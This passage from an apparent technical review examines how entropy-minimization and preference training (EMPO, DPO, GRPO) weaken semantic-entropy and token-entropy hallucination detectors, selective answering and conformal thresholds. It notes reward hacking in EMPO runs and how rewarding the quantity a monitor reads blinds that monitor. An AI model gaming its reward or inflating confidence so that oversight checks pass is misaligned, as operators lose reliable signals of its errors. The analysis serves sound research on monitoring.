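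The group tested ten models on eight sets of questions, for a total of 80 combinations. After they removed the difference in average entropy, the distributions for hallucinated and faithful responses still differed significantly in all 80. Statistical significance is weaker evidence here than usual, because each test pooled a very large number of tokens, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. The differences were also small. Before the correction for averages, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions had a median of 0.10.

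The gain in detection was also small. The score's average AUROC over the eight sets was 0.665 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.678 on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for average token entropy. Semantic entropy averaged 0.578 on GPT-4o-mini, so a measure that needs only one response can outperform one that needs several. These results use the version of the score that builds its reference from all responses, without labels. Villani and colleagues computed both the reference and the AUROC on the same 500 responses per combination, so the AUROC on new questions could be lower.

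They did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. A reference from before training would soon be out of date, because a general fall in entropy would make every response look faithful. Collecting a new reference would correct the scale. The maximum might also work better than the average if training leaves a response with many nearly certain tokens and a few uncertain ones, the pattern Tao and colleagues describe.

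Long responses would weaken that advantage. If 1% of tokens had high entropy even in faithful responses, and they occurred independently, a 100-token response would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-token response would have a 99% chance. Almost every long response would therefore have a high maximum token entropy. Villani and colleagues limited responses to 128 or 256 tokens, while Jin and colleagues allowed up to 4,096.

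## Sampling disagreement and semantic entropy when all samples agree

Token probabilities can still rank answers after training has pushed them all close to 1, as long as the operator stores enough digits. Sampling is a much coarser measure. If a model gives an alternative answer once in a thousand attempts, a detector that draws ten answers will almost always miss it, and the question will then look the same as one that the model always answers the same way.

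### An alternative that ten samples miss

In the bridge example, a model answers 1932 with probability 0.5, 1930 with 0.3 and 1923 with 0.2. Suppose that 1932 is wrong, and that the model answers an easier question with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the more likely answer is right. A good detector should assign more uncertainty to the bridge question.

A simple way to model sharpening is to raise every answer's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

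$$p_\alpha(a) = \frac{p(a)^\alpha}{\sum_b p(b)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the bridge probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. In theory, rewarding a response's log-probability has exactly this effect on whole responses. Putting that reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives a distribution proportional to $P_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ each round squares the probabilities. If every answer had a single wording and each round started from the current model, two rounds would give $\alpha = 4$ and four rounds $\alpha = 16$. (Under the majority-vote theorem, voting instead raises the leading answer and leaves the ratios among the others alone.)

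| | No sharpening | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact semantic entropy, bridge (nats) | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.0026 |
| Exact semantic entropy, easier question (nats) | 0.33 | 0.0015 | about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| All ten samples agree, bridge | 0.1% | 24% | 99.7% |
| All ten samples agree, easier question | 35% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Chance that samples rank the bridge as more uncertain | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

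The last row counts a tie as half, as AUROC does. The exact entropies rank the two questions correctly at every level of sharpening, so the signal remains in the distribution. At $\alpha = 16$, however, both questions nearly always produce ten matching answers, so a detector that uses only the samples does little better than chance.

Drawing more samples helps, but the number needed rises steeply with $\alpha$. A 95% chance of getting at least one answer other than 1932 takes 21 samples at $\alpha = 4$ and about 10,600 at $\alpha = 16$.

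### Ties at zero

When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, the question is a single-cluster question and its semantic entropy is zero. Using token probabilities doesn't change this in the standard version, which rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one, so a single cluster always has a probability of one.

Among single-cluster questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

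The effect on the whole set of questions depends on which answers end up at zero. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that belong to single-cluster questions, $b$ the share of wrong answers that do, and $A$ the AUROC among the remaining questions. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}ab + (1-a)(1-b)A$$

The term $a(1-b)$ covers pairs in which the samples agree on the correctly answered question and vary on the incorrectly answered one. Semantic entropy always ranks these pairs correctly. When the samples vary on the correctly answered question and agree on the other, it always ranks the pair wrongly, so those pairs add nothing.

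If $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.2$ and $A = 0.6$, the AUROC is 0.73. If training raises $a$ to 0.9 and $b$ to 0.8, it falls to 0.55. Frequent agreement is therefore harmless while the wrong answers stay out of it. (Ties also limit the coverage levels that an operator can choose.)

Some released models are wrong on a sizeable share of the questions where all their sampled answers agree. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. Their results imply that when all the samples for a question had the same meaning, 44% of Qwen's answers were wrong on CSQA and 25% on TriviaQA. The figures for ERNIE were 23% and 14%.

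Further training is not the only possible cause. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that errors which varied between samples became much rarer in larger models. Errors that a model repeated in every sample stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detector in the study had difficulty with these repeated errors. (The proposed remedy adds a probe on the activations of a second model.)

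### Base models often know how often they are right

For base models, the evidence suggests that agreement among samples is a meaningful sign of correctness. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. It took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's semantic confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

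The study included more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

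This is surprising, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Suppose a model's largest meaning group has probability $\pi$. One could multiply the probability of every response in that group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale the rest. For small adjustments, the average log loss over all questions with confidence $\pi$ changes at the rate

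$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = \pi - acc(\pi)$$

where $acc(\pi)$ is the share of those questions on which the group is right. If the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the rate is 0.10, so a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The loss has nothing to gain from such an adjustment only when confidence equals accuracy. The researchers prove this equivalence in full.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. They assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy to learn, and argue that this one is easy if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. To test this, they trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict that spread from the question alone. Models that could learn to do so were better calibrated.

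The argument covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which both minimize log loss, but not DPO, RLVR or label-free rewards. It therefore doesn't explain why a model would be calibrated after such training, though it doesn't prove that calibration must fail. In the experiments, many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The clearest comparison was between Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

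Reasoning step by step produced the opposite error in base models, making them underconfident. On school arithmetic, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of its samples gave that answer. Concentrating the samples on that answer would bring confidence closer to accuracy. Entropy minimization usually starts from models that reason step by step through mathematics, so part of the early fall in semantic entropy may correct this underconfidence.

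Calibration also matters for the single-cluster problem, because a calibrated base model should be right on nearly all questions where 50 samples agree, which keeps $b$ small. The 44% error rate Ma and Pan report on such questions would be hard to reconcile with good calibration. But that figure comes from a released chat model tested on different questions, with no base version for comparison.

### Agreement after preference training

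In the March 2026 preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu measured how often released models give only one answer when sampled repeatedly. In the main run, Liu sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on all of those questions, so its AUROC there is 0.500. Average token entropy, computed on one additional answer in which the model always picked its most probable token, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

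Liu then compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions. SFT in the table stands for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Single-cluster questions | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | none | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | full post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B SFT | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
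| Zephyr-7B | SFT, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3-8B SFT | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3-8B | SFT, then DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Qwen model hardly ever repeated itself before post-training, but afterward its answers fell into a single group on more than a quarter of the questions. Qwen's developers released no intermediate versions, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

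Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the other two series support this only weakly. In the Zephyr series, the single-cluster rate rose from 1.5% before DPO to 4.0% after it, or from three questions to eight out of 200. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of clusters by about as much as DPO did. In the last stage of the Tulu series, the single-cluster rate rose by one question, while the average number of clusters rose from 9.02 to 9.31. That stage combined DPO with RLVR, so their effects can't be separated.

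The explanation for why token entropy still works has a similar problem. According to Liu, DPO suppresses variety between responses much more than it suppresses token entropy. But in the Zephyr series, average token entropy fell by 34% between the base model and the DPO model, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while average semantic entropy fell by 13%, from 2.170 to 1.897. This series therefore doesn't show that DPO reduces token entropy less, though token entropy can still rank answers on single-cluster questions because it takes many different values there.

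### How much depends on the grouping

Liu's headline figure of 40% depends heavily on the method for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. The main method groups two answers if their Jaccard similarity is at least 40%, meaning that the letter pairs they share make up at least 40% of the distinct letter pairs found in either answer. A chain of similar answers can also link two answers that fall below this threshold.

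This similarity score measures spelling rather than meaning. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1930" contain 24 distinct letter pairs between them, counting spaces, and share 22, for a similarity of 0.92. The method would put these contradictory answers in one group. It can also separate two answers that agree but use different words.

Other methods gave very different rates:

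- Grouping by embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, produced a single cluster on 79% of the 790 questions.
- Entailment models, the approach in the original work on semantic entropy, gave 6% to 9% on the 200-question subset, where letter pairs gave 28.5%.
- For Mistral-7B-Instruct, letter pairs gave 1.0% on 200 questions, while two embedding models gave 78% and 92% on 50 of them.

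Liu calls the letter-pair method the most conservative of the three, but entailment gave lower rates. Entailment has its own bias, because two long answers with the same main point and different details do not entail each other. The true rate probably lies between the extremes, but it can't be determined from this study.

The two embedding models also disagreed about individual questions, with a correlation of only 0.033 between their group counts. This suggests that at least one of them doesn't reliably identify which questions have a single meaning, although Liu reads it as a sign of robustness because two independent methods both found high rates.

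The threshold results are also inconsistent. In the main text, the single-cluster rate under letter pairs rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. But a stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the rate cannot rise. In the appendix, it falls from 59% to 28.7% as the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.6, which is the right direction.

Answer length also changed the result. The main run capped answers at 40 tokens. In a test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the rate was 32% at that cap, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Answers averaged 27 words at the 40-token cap and 115 at the 200-token cap, so the shorter cap was cutting many of them off. Some of the agreement may therefore be only between opening phrases.

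Raising the temperature reduced the effect but did not remove it. With five samples per question on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

### What the detection scores can support

Calculating AUROC in Liu's study requires labeling each answer as right or wrong. A small Llama model did the labeling, and it agreed with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers 77.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and ranges from 0 at chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.487, which is moderate at best. The single-cluster rates don't depend on these labels, but every comparison between detectors does.

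All the detectors were weak on this test. Over the full 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, while semantic entropy had 0.548 when answers were clustered by letter pairs and 0.542 when they were clustered by embeddings. Clustering with three entailment models gave AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.512 on the smaller set. Semantic entropy reached only 0.572 on questions whose samples formed more than one cluster, so agreement among samples explains only part of the poor result.

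TruthfulQA probably explains much of the rest, since semantic entropy misses misconceptions that a model repeats. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA from their prediction of calibration because its questions differ systematically from the pretraining data.

Liu also tested token entropy on 500 school arithmetic problems, where it did much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.724. But response length in tokens scored 0.849 by itself, and adding entropy barely improved that score.

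The study shows that samples from released models often agree more than samples from their base versions, at least in the wording of short answers. Its largest gap is that Liu reports no detection score for the base models, so it doesn't show that semantic entropy detected errors better before post-training. Also, none of these models is known to have received label-free entropy minimization as a separate stage.

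Liu advises operators to sample ten answers per question and distrust sampling-based detectors if the answers form a single cluster on more than 5% of questions. Measuring this rate is sensible, but the cutoff isn't, because a strong model on easy questions could have a rate of 80% and a useful detector, provided that nearly all of those answers are right. An operator needs a labelled sample to find out how many of the agreed answers are wrong.

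### When agreement is the reward

EMPO, short for Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, is the most direct case, because the reward comes from the same groups that a semantic-entropy detector uses. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sample $G$ responses to a question, sort them into meaning groups and give each response the share of samples in its group:

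$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

where $c(i)$ is the group that contains response $i$. In the bridge example, the five responses with 1932 earn 0.5, the three with 1930 earn 0.3 and the two with 1923 earn 0.2. After the GRPO-style normalization, their scores are +0.96, −0.64 and −1.44. Training makes 1932 more likely, as voting would, and pushes hardest against the rarest answer.

This reward is tied exactly to sampling disagreement. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 across groups, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ responses, then

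$$D = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(1-\bar r)$$

For the bridge, $\bar r$ is 0.38 and $D$ is $\tfrac{10}{9} \times 0.62 = 0.69$, the value from the original example. Whenever the average reward rises, the detector's uncertainty score falls. Semantic entropy weights the groups differently, but it also reaches its minimum when all the responses agree.

Increasing the probability of the largest group raises the log loss used in pretraining if the model is already overconfident, but it never lowers the average reward under EMPO, however often that group is wrong.

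Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on either about 20,000 mathematics questions or 18,000 questions from a wider range of subjects. MMLU-Pro in the table is a multiple-choice test covering many academic fields.

| Model and test | Before, % | EMPO, % | GRPO with correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 28.1 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
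| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

(The version published at NeurIPS gives the 7B mathematics result as a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.)

Those gains are large for training that doesn't use correct answers as a reward, though some of the improvement on MMLU-Pro probably comes from better formatting. With five worked examples in the prompt and no training, the 3B model scored 35.3%, the 7B model 46.8% and the 14B model 51.4%. EMPO beat those scores only on the 7B and 14B models, by about 3 and 7 points.

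The training also has safeguards. It skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high, where the leading answer is least reliable. It also skips questions whose entropy is already very low, to avoid overconfidence, and clips extreme updates. But Zhang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty to improve performance.

The lower entropy limit may protect less than it seems to. In mathematics, EMPO draws seven responses per question, so the smallest nonzero entropy is 0.41 nats, from a six-to-one split. Any limit below that excludes only unanimous groups, which already produce no update because every response earns the same reward. The limit also acts on one question at a time, but Wilson and colleagues found that, in ordinary batches, most of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from training on other questions. A model could therefore keep becoming more certain of a wrong answer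 after training had stopped using that question.

The quality of the grouping also matters for training. For free-text questions, an early version of EMPO grouped answers with DeBERTa, a small language model of the kind that semantic-entropy detectors often use to judge entailment. Reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without getting better at the task, was frequent in these runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specializes in comparing answers worked better. An operator who monitors an EMPO-trained model with the same grouping model used to compute its reward is relying on a measure that training directly optimized.

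Semantic entropy fell steadily during EMPO training while accuracy rose. The researchers also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. EMPO did better than the base model for small $k$, but the base model caught up and sometimes overtook it when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. They conclude that training mostly makes the model select reasoning it could already produce. Some of the rarer answers that could have revealed uncertainty to a detector, including some correct ones, therefore no longer appear in the samples.

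Zhang and colleagues chose semantic entropy as a reward because earlier work had found that it detects hallucinations. They did not test whether it still detects them after training, and they report no AUROC for any uncertainty signal. Average entropy can fall and average accuracy can rise while the samples for the remaining errors come to agree on the same wrong answer. The training runs produced grouped samples for mathematics questions with known answers, which are enough to calculate how $a$ and $b$ changed. Without that calculation, EMPO is strong evidence that training can reduce semantic entropy, but only indirect evidence that the reduction hides errors.

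### Looking past the probabilities

Semantic Energy uses the logits directly to try to recover an uncertainty signal when every sample agrees. Softmax discards the logits' overall level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two tokens, for example, logits of 10 and 5 give the likelier one a probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 20 and 15. Ma, Pan and colleagues take a higher level as a sign that the model has trained more on similar material, based on studies of other networks in which familiar inputs tended to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

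The method samples $n$ responses and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then takes the logit $z(x_t)$ of each token the model chose, reverses its sign and averages over the $T_x$ tokens in the response. The uncertainty of a group $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} -z(x_t)$$

This uncertainty score equals the group's share of the samples times the average negative logit of its responses. When logits are positive, a group gets a lower score if it is larger or if its logits are higher. When all the samples agree, the share is 1, so the score depends only on the logits. Two such questions with average logits of 25 and 18 would score −25 and −18, so the second would count as more uncertain, although both have a semantic entropy of zero.

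| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, single-cluster questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

On single-cluster questions, the average AUROC is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. This is a real improvement, but detection is still weak.

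The study also leaves unclear how much of the improvement comes from the raw logits. Its baseline was semantic entropy, which is bound to fail on these questions. Average token entropy or log-probability would have been a fairer comparison. These scores can rank single-cluster answers differently, although Liu argues that all such scores must rank them identically. If a token has probability 0.6, its log-probability is the same whether the remaining 0.4 belongs to one alternative or is split equally among four, but the entropy is 0.67 nats with one alternative and 1.23 with four. Logits can also differ when all the probabilities match.

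Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits aren't a true measure of energy. Training with log loss doesn't determine their overall level, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the loss. Any meaning the level has must come from how developers initialize and regularize the network, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

Entropy minimization would also change the Semantic Energy score. By the EM-FT formula, each step raises the logits of tokens with probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others, and the changes add up to zero over the vocabulary. A confident model mostly chooses tokens whose logits go up, so the score would indicate less uncertainty whether or not the answer was true. Neither the EMPO paper nor the Semantic Energy paper tests the score on a model trained with EMPO.

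## Selective answering and monitoring with a weakened signal

An operator can use an uncertainty signal to withhold doubtful answers or to monitor for problems while a model trains. Either way, the most confident answers matter most, because they reach users without further checks. If training adds wrong answers to that group, a detector can keep a fairly high AUROC and still be useless at the error rates an operator will tolerate.

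### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the answers a system gives, against coverage as the threshold rises. If the signal is good, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the model's overall error rate at full coverage, whereas an uninformative signal gives a flat curve at that overall rate.

Ties put a floor under the curve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its semantic entropy takes only three values:

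| Semantic entropy | Questions | Right answers | Coverage up to here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40 | 28 | 40% | 30% |
| Medium | 30 | 16 | 70% | 37% |
| High | 30 | 6 | 100% | 50% |

The strictest threshold that accepts any questions accepts all 40 with an uncertainty score of zero, and 70% of those answers are right. No threshold can therefore raise accuracy by reducing coverage below 40%. The operator could answer a random subset of the 40, but expected accuracy would still be 70%.

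The AUROC in this example is 0.72. A signal that ranked 22 of the 50 right answers above all the others and tied the remaining 78 would have the same AUROC. The system could then answer 22% of questions without any errors, whereas with the signal in the table its error rate never falls below 30%. AUROC alone therefore doesn't show whether a signal ranks answers well in the range the operator needs.

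Phillips and colleagues found this problem in a released model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, the highest of all the methods they tried, but it couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% at any useful coverage. Thresholds fitted to strict error targets also let through far more errors than intended. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness reduced the AUROC to 0.791 but made lower error rates achievable. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the results at strict targets depend on a handful of answers.

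They also measured target calibration error, the average gap between the error rate an operator asks for and the one the system delivers. For Qwen3 4B on the same questions, adding the classifier raised AUROC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.722, but roughly doubled target calibration error, from 0.197 to 0.389. Both calibration error figures are noisy, but they show why an operator should measure errors at the intended threshold.

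A stricter measure is coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer with at most 5% of those answers wrong. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) reports this measure for a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLVR, using the confidence the model states when prompted. The model got 70.3% of mathematics questions right on average, but its coverage at 5% risk was zero. A separate classifier, fine-tuned to predict which of the model's answers were right, reached 33.6% coverage at the same risk.

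### Selective answering before and after GRPO

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared selective answering before and after GRPO on three models and three sets of factual questions. The reward was +1 if another model judged the answer correct against a reference answer, and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting. AUROC changed little for most signals on the two Qwen models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often fell substantially for log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy.

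The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the loss in ranking. The area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better, improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and signal. When models answered the same share of questions before and after training, training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons using semantic entropy or a classifier refitted to the trained model.

All nine exceptions used semantic entropy, and seven of them were on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The table shows some of the semantic entropy results on that set.

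| Model | Coverage | Selective risk before GRPO | Selective risk after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.4% | 17.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 41.1% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

On these questions, the trained models did better than they had before training when they answered more of them, but worse when they answered only the ones they were surest of. Before training, cutting the share of questions Qwen2.5 answered from 50.6% to 14.7% lowered its error rate by 26 percentage points. After training, the same cut lowered it by only 6 points.

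Ties at zero entropy would flatten the curve in this way, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions had zero entropy. Both Qwen models improved on the other two datasets at every coverage level compared, so the loss wasn't universal. Because this training used correct answers, it raised accuracy more reliably than a label-free reward would.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

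Conformal methods use held-out questions with known answers to set a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. One of them, conformal risk control, suits a system that either answers or abstains. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies it to the confident-error rate, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. With $n$ labelled questions and a limit of $\alpha$, the standard rule picks the most permissive threshold for which

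$$\frac{\text{errors let through}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 500 labelled questions and a 5% limit on the confident-error rate, at most 24 errors may pass the threshold. The expected confident-error rate on a new question is then at most 5%, if the same model scores the labelled questions and the new one, and if these questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

This rate counts abstentions in its denominator, so a system that always abstains meets any limit. The guarantee limits how often users receive a wrong answer, but it does not directly ensure that any given answer is reliable.

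Refitting a threshold after training can therefore restore the guarantee without restoring the signal. Suppose a model has zero semantic entropy on 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 of them right. If errors are limited to 5% of all questions, a threshold at zero meets the limit with two errors, ignoring the small correction for sample size. After training, 60 questions have zero entropy, and the model gets 42 of them right. The old threshold now allows 18 errors. A refitted threshold has to reject all 100 questions, because it can't separate the 60 at zero. The system could instead answer about 17 of those 60, chosen at random. That would meet the limit with about five errors, but 30% of its answers would still be wrong.

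Evidence from outside language models also supports this distinction. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal selection on molecular predictions. When the calibration data matched the molecules being screened, the share of false discoveries was consistent with the target, but the selected batch was no more precise than one of the same size chosen by plain ranking. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studied when to send a case to a simpler model. Recalibrating the scores greatly lowered ECE but didn't always raise coverage.

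*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold for accepting a question and another for deciding how many candidate answers to return. It assumes that the model and its scores stay fixed, so an operator has to repeat the calibration after further training.

### Old thresholds on new checkpoints

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured the effect of keeping an old threshold. They fine-tuned five models of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters on sequences of tasks, using supervised learning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The tests were mostly classification and multiple choice. For each question, the conformal method returned a set of labels, and they set its threshold so that 90% of these sets would contain the right label. They call this share coverage, which here does not mean the share of questions a system answers.

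In the most pronounced case, the share fell from 92% to 61% on Llama-3 8B while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. On average across the models and the seven classification sequences, the share fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

Some of the stability in accuracy is misleading, however. In a run with the smaller Pythia-1.4B, training on a sentiment task cut the share on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, from 87% to 34%. Accuracy moved by two points, but it had little room to fall because it started at 30%, about the level of random guessing among MNLI's three labels.

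Shihab's group then refitted the threshold on the new model, using 200 labelled examples per task. On the hardest sequence with Llama-3 8B, the old threshold left a shortfall of 33.1 points. Refitting a temperature for each task reduced the shortfall to 11.4 points. Fitting a single threshold to all tasks together reduced it to 5.6, and fitting a separate threshold for each task reduced it to 1.8. With 50 examples per task, the shortfall was 4.8 points, and with 1,000 it was 0.6.

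These are good results for the guarantee, but Shihab and colleagues don't report how many labels the sets contained. Sets can get back to containing the right label 90% of the time just by including more labels, and a set that includes every label is always right but is no use to the user. One of their tables also shows an accuracy loss of 1.9 points after refitting, compared with about 8 elsewhere. Refitting the threshold can't change the model's accuracy, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

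The researchers attribute the damage to shifts in the distribution of scores. Across tasks and training steps, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions explained 89% of the variance in lost coverage, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. The 89% figure is less impressive than it looks because coverage at the old threshold is one point on the cumulative distribution, which makes a close link almost inevitable.

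Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, prove a limit on how much coverage can fall when an old threshold is kept after a model update. The limit depends on how far the new model's probabilities are from the true ones, measured by expected excess log loss. It gives little assurance after entropy minimization, which doesn't aim to reduce log loss and can increase it. Recalibrating restores the full guarantee in their system too, but makes the sets of answers larger.

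### Rewarding and monitoring the same quantity

Label-free training often rewards the quantity that a detector measures. A common objection is that such a quantity can't then serve as an independent check. The argument has four premises:

1. Training makes the rewarded quantity rise, on new questions as well as the training ones.
2. The detector reads the same quantity, or one that moves closely with it.
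3. The quantity can rise on wrong answers without making them right.
4. A high reading is evidence of correctness only to the extent that right answers produce it more often than wrong ones do.

If training raises the readings of wrong answers enough, a high reading becomes weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{high})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

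Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence is high on 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A high-confidence answer is then right 86% of the time. If training raises accuracy to 60% but also raises those shares to 95% and 70%, a high-confidence answer is right only 67% of the time, so confidence has become a less reliable check even though the model is more accurate.

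The premises show only that this can happen. Confidence readings can rise on every answer and keep their order, and then a new threshold repairs the detector. A short run may also raise accuracy before it does much harm to the signal, but agreement's lead over accuracy grew even in Wilson and colleagues' 20-step run with majority votes.

The argument is also weaker when confidence already matches correctness, but ordinary calibration isn't a close enough match. Suppose a calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. If training raises every probability to nearly 100%, the model gives the 40 wrong answers with almost full confidence. Confidence remains a useful check if nearly all the leading answers are right, or if training raises the probabilities of right answers more than those of wrong ones.

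A model's confidence can be both rewarded and monitored if the reward also depends on whether its answers are correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach rewarded a model's stated confidence this way, giving a higher reward when the confidence was above an acceptance threshold for a right answer or below it for a wrong one. In mathematics, coverage at 5% risk was 42.4%, compared with zero for the model trained on accuracy alone. It was 15.9% on general-knowledge and reasoning tests outside the training subject. A label-free reward lacks this link to correctness, which is why the third premise matters most. Adding a second uncertainty signal doesn't necessarily help, because training can inflate both together.

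### Falling entropy as an alarm

Average entropy is easy to track during training because it needs no labels. It is a poor alarm on its own. If $A$ is accuracy, and $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average entropies of right and wrong answers, the overall average is

$$\bar H = A\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-A)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

A model's average entropy can fall because it makes fewer errors or because its errors become harder to detect. Suppose a model has 50% accuracy, with an entropy of 0.4 nats on right answers and 1.2 on wrong ones. Its average entropy is 0.8. If accuracy rises to 75% and the two entropies stay the same, the average falls to 0.6. It also falls to 0.6 if accuracy stays at 50% and only the entropy of wrong answers changes, dropping to 0.8.

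Entropy fell in both successful and failed training runs. Under EMPO, it dropped as accuracy rose, while He and colleagues saw the majority-vote reward keep rising as its agreement with correct answers collapsed. Steady token entropy doesn't rule out a problem, because the final answers can still converge. A sudden fall in entropy is a good reason to label some answers and check whether the model has become more confident in its errors.

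### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain in its own text by saying that it doesn't know or that a question lacks information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

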